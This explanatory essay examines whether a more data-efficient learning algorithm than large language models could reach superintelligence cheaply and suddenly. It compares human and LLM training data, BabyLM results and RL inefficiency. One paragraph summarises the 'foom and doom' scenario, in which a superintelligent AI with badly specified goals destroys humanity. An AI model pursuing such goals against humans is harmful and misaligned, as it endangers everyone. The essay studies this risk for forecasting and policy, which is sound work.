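# Could a far more data-efficient kind of AI than large language models reach superintelligence?

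## The claim and the steps it rests on

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Most can now also handle images and operate software. LLMs learn from more writing than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. People learn from a small fraction as much material. A child picks up a language from the talk around it, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and some adults go on to do original science.

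Some researchers infer from this difference that the brain uses a better learning method than LLMs do, that the method is fairly simple, and that whoever finds it could build superintelligence quickly and on modest hardware. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all fields. Others think the difference has ordinary causes, or that someone would have found such a method by now, or that LLMs will reach superintelligence first. The question also matters for policy, because anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring a few giant data centres is assuming that advanced AI will need them.

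### How developers train a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers start with a network whose weights, or parameters, are random numbers, and run text through it in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help predict what people write. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner comes to produce what others produced in the same situation.

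A network fresh from pretraining continues documents and makes a poor assistant. According to Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, developers usually train it further on example answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer it towards the kind of answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. More recently, developers have added a version with automatic marking. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, compares it to a gym where the model attempts coding or mathematics tasks with clear right answers, a program checks the results, and success earns a reward. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, calls this a way of manufacturing data. Developers use computation to find good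 solutions, sometimes with thousands of attempts per task, and then train the model to predict them. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a solution, so the companies also pay for huge numbers of worked examples by human experts.

Researchers disagree about how much the RL stage adds. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies brain algorithms and AI safety at the nonprofit Astera, argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that it adds far less than its share of the computing budget suggests. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas in RL a long attempt at a mathematics problem may yield only a single pass or fail. He cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that a model without this stage could generally solve the same problems as its RL-trained counterpart if it had up to a thousand or so tries. Liu and colleagues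 (2025) report the opposite for some tasks, and Byrnes himself warns that the experiments are old and used open models well behind the frontier. One reader objected that the amount of information is a bad measure, since a little can matter a great deal if it governs how the model reasons. Byrnes agrees that going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten is a big deal in practice, wherever the underlying knowledge came from.

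After training, an LLM's weights are fixed, and nothing a user types changes them. The model can still learn in context, though. Given a page of rules for a newly invented card game, a good LLM will play it, sometimes well. This is fast learning, but it lasts only as long as the rules stay in the prompt, and the ability to learn this way came from training on trillions of tokens. So an LLM can look like a fast learner if one counts only the text in the prompt, or a very slow one if one also counts the training data.

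### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. People in this debate often confuse the two, but one can rise while the other falls.

Take two models that end up equally good at predicting text. Model A has 10 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens; model B has 200 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives:

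- Model A: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP
- Model B: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

B trains on a fifth as much data as A but does four times as much arithmetic. Both models are invented, but the tradeoff is realistic. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a scaling law for their Chinchilla model, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. It predicts almost the same error for A and B. The tradeoff has a limit, though. Patel estimates from the same formula that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as a model of the size that takes the least arithmetic to train to the same error.

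In the argument about brains, the small number of words a child learns from does not by itself show how much computation an AI would need to learn as the child does. A future system might learn from as few words by going over each sentence ten thousand times, and so use more computation than any LLM. One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post expects roughly this, with data-efficient models needing far more computation than today's models. Byrnes expects large gains in both data efficiency and computational efficiency, and his conclusion depends on both.

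### The five steps

Byrnes made the fullest case for a cheap and sudden route to superintelligence in June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He does not number his steps, but the inference from human learning to that conclusion needs five:

1. People learn from far less data than LLMs do.
2. A better learning algorithm is a large part of the reason.
3. That algorithm is simple enough for researchers to find.
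4. A machine running it would go well past human level.
5. It would do so with little computation and little further research.

Each of these can be false while everything above it is true.

Patel puts the gap in training data between humans and language models at close to a millionfold if one counts words, but the figure depends on whether sights and sounds are included and whether evolution counts as a sort of training. Even if the gap survives those adjustments, it might come from a head start in the genome, a bigger network or better-chosen experiences rather than from the algorithm. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, told Transformer that humans may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world. If he is right, an engineer who copied the brain's method would get a system that learns quickly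 about faces and social life but is perhaps nothing special at predicting how a protein folds.

The brain's algorithm may also be better than an LLM's but complicated, since evolution had no reason to keep it simple. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* remarked that the brain looks far more complex than an LLM. Even a simple algorithm could be hard to find, as many short proofs took a very long time to discover.

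If researchers do find such an algorithm, they would have a machine that learns about as well as a person, and one person alone can't do much. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), credits human dominance to culture, the accumulation of insights across many people and generations, and expects superintelligent machines to owe their abilities mostly to vast knowledge and hardware. Byrnes answers that a computer can run the same algorithm with more neurons, at higher speed, and in many copies that share what they learn. This is a strong reply because a machine could have these advantages over any brain, whatever the details of the algorithm, but it doesn't establish how much difference they would make.

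The first commenter disagrees with Byrnes about the last step, though he does not deny that the core is simple. He points out that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet it-took many years of research to get from there to current systems. He expects early, inefficient versions of any new method to run on huge clusters and to take over large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers would probably also combine the new method with LLMs, which would make the transition even smoother. On this view, superintelligence still arrives, perhaps even from a brain-like algorithm, but it is expensive to build at first and people have warning that it is coming.

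Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33 percent. But the steps are not equally doubtful, and the consequences of a failure depend on which step fails. If the last one fails, superintelligence would be expensive to reach instead of cheap. If the second fails, the human example is little evidence of what a new algorithm could do.

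### Byrnes's version

Byrnes's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an old scenario in which a small team with little hardware builds an AI that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent ("foom"). The AI then destroys humanity ("doom") because nobody knows how to give it decent goals. Byrnes thinks this scenario is roughly right, though most AI safety researchers today consider it extremely unlikely or already refuted. He hopes the people trying to find the algorithm keep failing, at least until someone has a plan for making the resulting AI safe.

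Byrnes begins from the claim that LLMs are not artificial general intelligence (AGI). His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention, and as of June 2025 none could. Humans do such things without help from any higher being, so some algorithm can do them. Byrnes believes that LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and that no amount of further scaling or RL will change that.

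The test is a good one for long, unaided projects, but failing it would not by itself show that a system is missing an algorithm. The system might only lack reliability or memory, which ordinary engineering could supply. Byrnes says he will not argue in the post for his belief that LLMs can never get there. In the comments to his 2026 post, he still held that LLMs can't do a kind of "figuring things out", "not now and not ever", but admitted that he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions, which makes the belief hard to check against new models.

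Byrnes's positive argument is based on the human brain. He takes the cortex, the folded outer layer, to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole extent, and he calls what it runs a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He adds that even a reader who doubts this about the cortex has to accept that the recipe for the whole brain fits into a small genome. Brains built from the same recipe, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science and rockets. The data gap plays little part in this argument, which rests on what brains can do. Others, Patel among them, supply the figures on how little data brains need.

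Byrnes also has more radical expectations for such an algorithm than most forecasters do. He thinks it will take on new lines of work without anyone doing research and development to adapt it, whereas economists think people will have to do that research and LLM optimists think AIs will do it. A person with an ordinary brain can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and Byrnes expects one AI design to learn to control robots, do industrial design and handle everything else in the same way. He guesses that training it would take about one gaming graphics card, that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, and that all this is "probably 5 to 25 years" off, though he has little confidence in the dates.

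### The debate of 2008

This debate predates LLMs. In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's main argument was about self-improvement, which he compared to reinvested interest in *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008). If a constant effort improves a system at a steady rate *m*, its ability grows linearly, *y = mt*, but if the ability itself does the improving, then *dy/dt = my* and growth is exponential. He thought that combining several such feedback loops would make the process either fizzle or explode, with only a narrow range of conditions producing gradual growth. As weaker evidence, he noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, which "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence past which a mind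 becomes far more powerful.

Byrnes keeps the hint but gives self-improvement a smaller role. He thinks the jump comes from finding the core algorithm, and that the decisive part is over by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself.

Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. If a few great insights were enough to get far ahead of everyone else, this team should have done so. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. After facing Yudkowsky again in a live debate in 2011, he wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that their whole disagreement came down to how "chunky and powerful"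 the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He leaves out speed and copying because every competing AI team would have those.

LLMs have so far borne out part of what Hanson said. In a later discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one commenter says Hanson was right about human content, because the systems behind the current excitement rely so heavily on imitating people. The same commenter says Yudkowsky was right that developers mostly retrain each system without reusing the previous one. None of this could change Byrnes's view much, because he agrees that LLMs depend on human content and takes it as a sign that they are the wrong kind of system.

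### Who holds what

The view that scaling LLMs will suffice took hold in the 2020s. Before then, most researchers looked to architectural changes for progress, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance now treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, even if many of them would say, when asked, that a new idea or two may be needed.

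Several prominent builders of AI are less sure, and Transformer collects their statements. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company in 2025 that scaling LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI. He is now building systems that learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field is returning to an "age of research", but with big computers. David Silver, long the head of RL research at DeepMind, has raised over a billion dollars to seek superintelligence through trial and error, without imitating human data. Silver's approach resembles Byrnes's picture in avoiding imitation, but it does not bet on data efficiency, since his game-playing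 program AlphaZero needed millions of games against itself. Doubting LLMs in any of these ways does not imply that their replacement will be cheap or sudden.

Patel accepts that the data gap is enormous and that bigger models will not close it, but he thinks it may not matter much for business, because a company pays for the wasteful training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that needing a new paradigm, a family of AI systems with a different basic method, would not put AGI far off. His rule is that the wait for the next breakthrough tends to be about as long as the time since the last one. The LLM is nine years old by his count, so the median wait for something as important is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three. The rule is crude, and he uses it only to show that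 AGI could need a new paradigm without being decades away.

Yarrow Bouchard starts from nearly the same premise as Byrnes but puts AGI far off. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, that current systems learn slowly from a lot, and that scaling won't fix this. Bouchard concludes that AGI has less than a 0.1 percent chance of arriving by 2032. Byrnes also doubts that anyone will get there within five years, so they disagree less about the near term than that figure suggests. They differ over what is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, November 2025) lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The time to AGI then depends on how long each takes to solve. Byrnes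 would see them as symptoms of one missing algorithm, so a single discovery could solve most of them.

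## How much less data people need

The claim that people learn from far less data than LLMs usually rests on a count of words. The most quoted figure for children is 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. It comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition held since 2023 in which teams train language models on no more words than a child hears. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, whose author thinks unfair comparisons explain most of the gap, uses an estimate from Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) that children under about four hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age twelve, which the BabyLM organisers round up generously to 100 million.

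In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel also counts reading, and supposes that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days that makes 210 million words, which he rounds to about 200 million tokens. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) give a figure of about 50 million words by age five, when a child's grammar is already close to an adult's. The human count is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three. Some of those words may teach very little, since Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which overheard talk did little for children learning English.

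For language models, the LessWrong essay lists open ones, whose developers publish the size of the training data: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At three quarters of a word per token, the ratios are as follows.

| Learner | Tokens of language | A 15-trillion-token model has | A 40-trillion-token model has |
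|---|---|---|---|
| Child of five (Bazin and colleagues) | 67 million | 225,000 times as many | 600,000 times as many |
| Child of 12 or 13 (BabyLM) | 133 million | 110,000 times as many | 300,000 times as many |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 75,000 times as many | 200,000 times as many |

Patel's "close to a million fold" holds only if closed models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, the very top of his range. The LessWrong essay gives "roughly four orders of magnitude", but its own figures imply about five. A fair summary of the word counts is that models train on a hundred thousand times as many words as a person encounters, or somewhat more.

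That factor doesn't measure data efficiency, because it compares learners with different skills. An LLM learns contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which a twelve-year-old hasn't learned, and nobody knows how much of the 15 trillion tokens a model would need to learn only what the twelve-year-old knows. LLMs are also better than people at guessing the next token, the task they are pretrained on. The count for the child also leaves out much of the child's data, since it includes words but nothing else the child sees, hears or touches.

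### Adding sight and the other senses

LeCun made the best-known attempt to include the senses, in lecture slides from 2024. He multiplied the number of fibres in the optic nerves by a data rate and by the time a small child spends awake:

- Sight, first four years: 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes
- Text for an LLM: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

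By these numbers, a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as an LLM, and a twelve-year-old about 170 times as much.

The LessWrong essay corrects three of the inputs. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from nerve cells in guinea-pig retinas under natural stimuli, and from this estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through roughly a million cells. That is 10 bits per second for each fibre, where LeCun had 80. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth to the total and doesn't double it. And the largest open training set is now four times the size LeCun used. The new sum is:

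- Sight: 10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 = 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second
- Up to age twelve: 1.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes
- Text: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

A token carries about four bits because it has about four characters, each with about one bit of real information. On this estimate, sight alone gives the child 15 times as much information as the text gives the LLM. The essay's author guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together double that.

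This comparison discounts predictable information more heavily in text than in vision. One bit per character counts only what a very good predictor could not guess from the context. The ten bits per fibre are measured after the retina's own compression, which is much cruder. They still include repetition over longer periods, and a child who looks at the same kitchen wall for ten minutes learns little from the last five. The author concedes that the calculation does not account for this slower repetition. So 15 is probably too high for the amount of new information, though it is hard to say by how much.

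Patel's count is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens from birth to adulthood. At four bits per token, the retinal figure would amount to 600 trillion tokens by age twelve, thousands of times more than his. Patel doesn't show his calculation, but the difference is very likely in what each figure counts as a token. A model that looked at one picture per second and cut each picture into 300 tokens would take in about 110 billion tokens over the waking hours of eighteen years, in the middle of Patel's range. Each token would replace about 40,000 bits of signal from the eye. This assumes that a rough summary of a scene is enough to learn from.

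Whether people or LLMs have had more data depends on the unit. A child has had about ten times as much data as an LLM when measured in bits, but in Patel's tokens, the open models have had a hundred or more times as much as even an adult. Byrnes adds, in a comment on the LessWrong essay, that frontier models also train on images, and that a fair count would have to include those in the models' total.

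### What happens without sight or hearing

Byrnes points out that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks where the missing sense is directly relevant. If the volume of sensory data made people intelligent, they should be at a great disadvantage. He estimates that sight supplies more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5 percent. On those figures, a blind child would get at most 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age twelve, about a seventh the size of the text corpus, while a sighted child gets fifteen times the corpus. Patel makes the same argument without the percentages.

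The percentages are uncertain, because Byrnes gives them from memory and says the right way to calculate them is controversial. If the other senses together carry as much information as sight, as the LessWrong author guesses, a blind child still takes in about fifteen times as much information as the corpus contains. The argument also shows only that people can do without sight. A blind child learns about shape, space, and cause and effect by touching things and moving around, so perhaps people can learn much the same things through either sight or touch, and one is enough.

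Deafblindness would be a harder test, but it gives little clean evidence. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months, had almost no language until she was nearly seven, and later earned a university degree. But she is only one person, and she could see and hear before her illness. Deafblindness from birth is very rare and often comes with other brain damage, so an average over such children would be weak evidence about the effect of missing data.

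Losing access to language does more harm than losing sight. Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. Those who spend their early years without full access to speech or signing often have lasting difficulties with grammar, even after decades of using a sign language. A small amount of language at the right age therefore seems to matter more than a large amount of visual input, which is a reason to take the word counts seriously. It is also a reason to doubt Patel's further claim that deaf people who sign and read become fully intelligent on far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, since a deaf child with signing parents gets language through signs all day, and Patel doesn't estimate how much.

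### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge avoids most of these counting problems by fixing the amount of text and comparing the results. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, the latest with official findings. Teams could train on up to 100 million words or, in a separate track, up to 10 million. They could choose their own texts or use the organisers' collection, which has 29 million words of conversation with children, with the rest drawn from children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation. A model could go over its words about ten times, so an entry in the larger track may have processed a billion words. Children hear most sentences once, although they can remember and think over what they heard.

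The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Other tests cover reading comprehension, knowledge of the world, and whether the words that are hard for a model are also hard for people.

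The entries that did best changed the training task or the network. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words. It averaged 58.4 points, below the 63.0 of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. GPT-BERT learns both to fill gaps and to predict the next word. In the 10-million-word track, the winning team hid whichever words were hardest for its model to predict and scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best baseline. In another track, a larger model graded stories written by the small model, and the winner beat its baseline by 0.3 points. The most popular idea was to arrange the text from easy to hard, as adults are thought to do for children. According to Bazin and colleagues, sorting the text this way by hand has brought no consistent improvement over the years.

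Adding pictures hasn't helped so far. The 2025 track for text with images drew one entry, which scored below the organisers' baselines. The organisers folded the track into the others for 2026 because few teams had taken part and no entry had beaten a baseline (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). This is weak evidence against the view that children learn language from few words because they also see what the words refer to. Captioned photographs capture little of a child's experience, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied held the entries back.

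On BLiMP, the small models come close to people. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT had the best scores, 81 percent after 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million, while a single adult gets roughly 90 percent. Some 2025 entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On reading comprehension and inference, however, all of them remained well behind both that model and people.

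The small models also fail on some constructions that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front and says "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Moving the first "is" instead would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained models on transcripts of conversations with children and found that they did not follow the child's rule. Bazin and colleagues report that small models hardly do better than chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 to 50 million words makes no difference. Askari and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

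The fourth round is under way, with its workshop due in Budapest at the end of October 2026, and the public leaderboards show no breakthrough. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the new multilingual track was 80.75 percent in early May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists 127 entries in the 10-million-word track, where its own model ranks eighth on grammar with 72.3 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for a plain GPT-2. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2 percent for a model with 12 million parameters, close to the 71.7 percent of a GPT-BERT with 31 million. These scores are lower than those of 2024, when teams could train on the same text as many times as they liked and those that used more computation tended to score higher. Some of the earlier data efficiency probably came from this extra computation.

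Training on words alone seems to work least well for knowledge of the world. *Relational Attention* reports the highest score on the 100-million-word leaderboard for EWoK, a test of everyday physical and social knowledge, as 59.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. A twelve-year-old knows that a dropped glass breaks from having seen it happen. The BabyLM results therefore leave open the possibility that the senses matter, at least for learning about things rather than grammar.

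In four years of the competition, academic teams have not produced a small model that learns language as well as a child does from a child's share of words. This doesn't prove that the child has a better algorithm, since differences in size and computation could also explain the gap. The organisers' baselines have about 30 to 120 million parameters, far fewer than the brain has connections, and Choshen and colleagues mention estimates that a child has more computation available than the entries use.

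### Skills that come after the basics

People also need far less data than LLMs to learn particular skills after a general education. Driving is the usual example. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and the Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to get a licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on public roads, 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system switched on.

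A teenager starts those lessons with sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching others drive. Patel says that even counting all sixteen years, the machines have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours, and Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, which is only about 75 times as much. To reach Patel's figure, one has to add the simulated miles or use Tesla's fleet, whose 10 billion miles would take about 3,700 times the teenager's waking hours. These mileages also don't measure how much driving a car needed to learn from, since a system that could already drive drove most of Waymo's miles. And a company that runs driverless taxis has to meet a higher standard than a seventeen-year-old taking a driving test.

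Byrnes accepts that thirty hours of lessons can't be compared directly with Waymo's data. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from thirty hours in a real car. If one existed, he says, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The LessWrong author replies that there is a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If the two years are continuous, that is still about 17,500 hours, or 350 times the Florida requirement.

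The gap in computer games looks similar. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019 after training on 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then on games against copies of itself. DeepMind's paper doesn't say how many years of self-play this took, so the LessWrong author worked it out. Twelve training setups each generated around 25,000 new steps of play per second, each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time, and training lasted 44 days:

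12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,300 years

A person can become a competitive player in well under a year, though competitive players are not always in the top league. People also already know what soldiers, walls and maps are when they start. Byrnes argues that self-play should count in comparisons with people, even though the machine generated all that experience itself without needing more from outside. Someone who replays a chess game in his head is not paying attention to the world meanwhile, so imagined practice uses up waking hours just as real practice does.

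LLMs practise just as laboriously during RL, making hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, which Patel contrasts with a student's one or two. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculates how much each attempt can teach in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess most of that from context, but each token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail grading, the model writes a chain of reasoning, often more than 10,000 tokens long, and then receives at most one bit. At 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For long software tasks, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the information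 per token by another factor of a hundred.

One bit is the best case and requires that the model succeed half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt yields on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, which is only 0.08 for a task the model solves once in a hundred tries. Even in the best case, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each return 1,000 bits for ten million tokens of work. The model would get as much from about 330 tokens of ordinary text, which is less than a page.

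Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, that graders can award partial marks, and that some bits are worth more than others. He suspects that the low yield mainly makes models narrow, so that they become very good at what they practise and gain little elsewhere. The low yield also reflects the teaching as much as the learner. A student who gets a problem wrong can read the worked solution or ask a teacher where the mistake was, and would also learn slowly from nothing but a thousand passes and fails. The extra attempts use more computation, but the number of distinct problems, which is the data in the ordinary sense, is far smaller than the number of attempts.

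### Fast learning in the prompt

In-context learning is much faster. A trained LLM can often use a new notation after seeing one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. Scores have also risen steeply on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples. The LessWrong author compares in-context learning to a child hearing the word "zebra" once while looking at a striped horse. The child already knows about animals and stripes and only has to attach a label. On this view, it is misleading to count the trillions of tokens an LLM was trained on as data needed to learn the new skill.

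Patel replies that new skills still take a lot of data to teach, even after pretraining. Companies pay hundreds of experts per skill for worked examples, and some specialists even turn old documents into polished Word files, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. In robotics, he says, millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have still not been enough for complex, open-ended work. Both observations can be right. A new notation mostly rearranges things the model already knows, so a prompt is enough to teach it. Doing a whole job reliably takes a great deal of judgement that is hard to write into a prompt, and so far developers have had to train it into the weights.

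Models trained on about as many words as a child hears do not learn well in context. Charpentier and colleagues could not get in-context learning to work robustly after 100 million words of training. They cite Olsson and colleagues' (2022) finding that the internal circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is roughly 20 to 40 times as much language as a child hears by age twelve.

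An LLM starts each session with the same weights, so it loses such lessons when the prompt is gone, whereas a learner driver builds on earlier hours of practice. One workaround is to have the model write notes and give them back to it at the start of each session. This works for facts and rules, but less well for anything people can't put into words, such as how hard to brake on a wet road. The notes also take up space in the prompt that the task may need.

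## Explanations that need no new paradigm

Samuel Knoche's LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), which corrected LeCun's calculation, makes the fullest case that the gap has ordinary causes. Knoche argues that people bring years of relevant knowledge to each new task, that the brain is much larger than any artificial network, and that developers had so much text that they never needed to use it efficiently. He adds that the brain probably practises inside a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next, and that LLM training does not yet include this kind of practice. He thinks most of the methods that LLM training lacks already exist in some form, and that most of them use extra computation to gain data efficiency.

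If Knoche is right, an undiscovered algorithm is not a large part of why people need less data, and the second step of the argument for cheap superintelligence fails. He doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes. Together, the causes have to explain a roughly 100,000-fold difference in data if only words count, or at least a 100-fold difference if Patel's sensory tokens count too.

### Knowing what to expect

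Suppose a game follows one of a million equally likely rules, and each observation eliminates half of the remaining rules. A player needs about twenty observations to find the right one, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A player who knows in advance that only eight of the rules are plausible needs three. Both players reason in the same way but start with different knowledge. In general, a learner who initially gives the right rule a probability *p* needs about log₂(1/*p*) such observations, so accurate prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data needed.

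One commenter on Knoche's essay pointed out that the expectations need not be detailed. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It starts with no facts about the world, yet it learns anything simple from little data. Nobody can run it, because it needs infinite computation. A general preference for simple explanations could therefore, in principle, achieve much of what Knoche attributes to experience, but nobody knows how to get it with little computation.

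Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much expectations help people play a video game with platforms, ladders and dangers. They made versions of the game that each hid one kind of clue. One replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, covered the background with textures so that players could not tell which surfaces would hold them, made things that work alike look different, or turned the game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down a lot. When the main clues about objects were all hidden at once, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and many players wandered almost at random and resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes hardly affected an RL agent driven by curiosity, which the researchers tested on a smaller game of the same type. It slowed down only when things that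 work alike no longer looked alike.

So familiar clues made people at least ten times faster in this game. Their prior knowledge probably helps even more than that, because players of the disguised game still knew how to steer a figure around a screen and expected objects to stay where they were. But the experiment changed only which knowledge people could use, so it can't show how good the human learning method is. Either their remaining knowledge or a fast general learning method could explain why people still finished the disguised game.

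Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did the reverse and gave a machine human-like expectations. They built into their program the notions that a game consists of objects, that these move and collide according to simple physics, and that some of them are agents with goals. The program works out which rules of this kind fit what it has seen, then tries out plans in a simulation of those rules. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as fast as people do. This shows that fast learning of such games doesn't require an unknown algorithm, provided that someone supplies the right notions. But because the programmers wrote those notions in, the result doesn't explain how a learner could acquire them, and games made of objects and goals suit them unusually well. The program also differs from an LLM in its method as well as its starting knowledge, since it is not a deep neural network and it plans inside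 a model of the game.

Prior knowledge explains much of the advantage that an experienced person has over an untrained network, as in driving and video games. It explains much less of the gap between the number of words a person and an LLM learn from, because the person's count starts at birth. A teenager who learns to drive quickly draws on sixteen years of earlier learning, during which they encountered far fewer words than an LLM does in training. Unless that earlier knowledge came from the genome, whose capacity is small, how a child acquires it still needs explaining.

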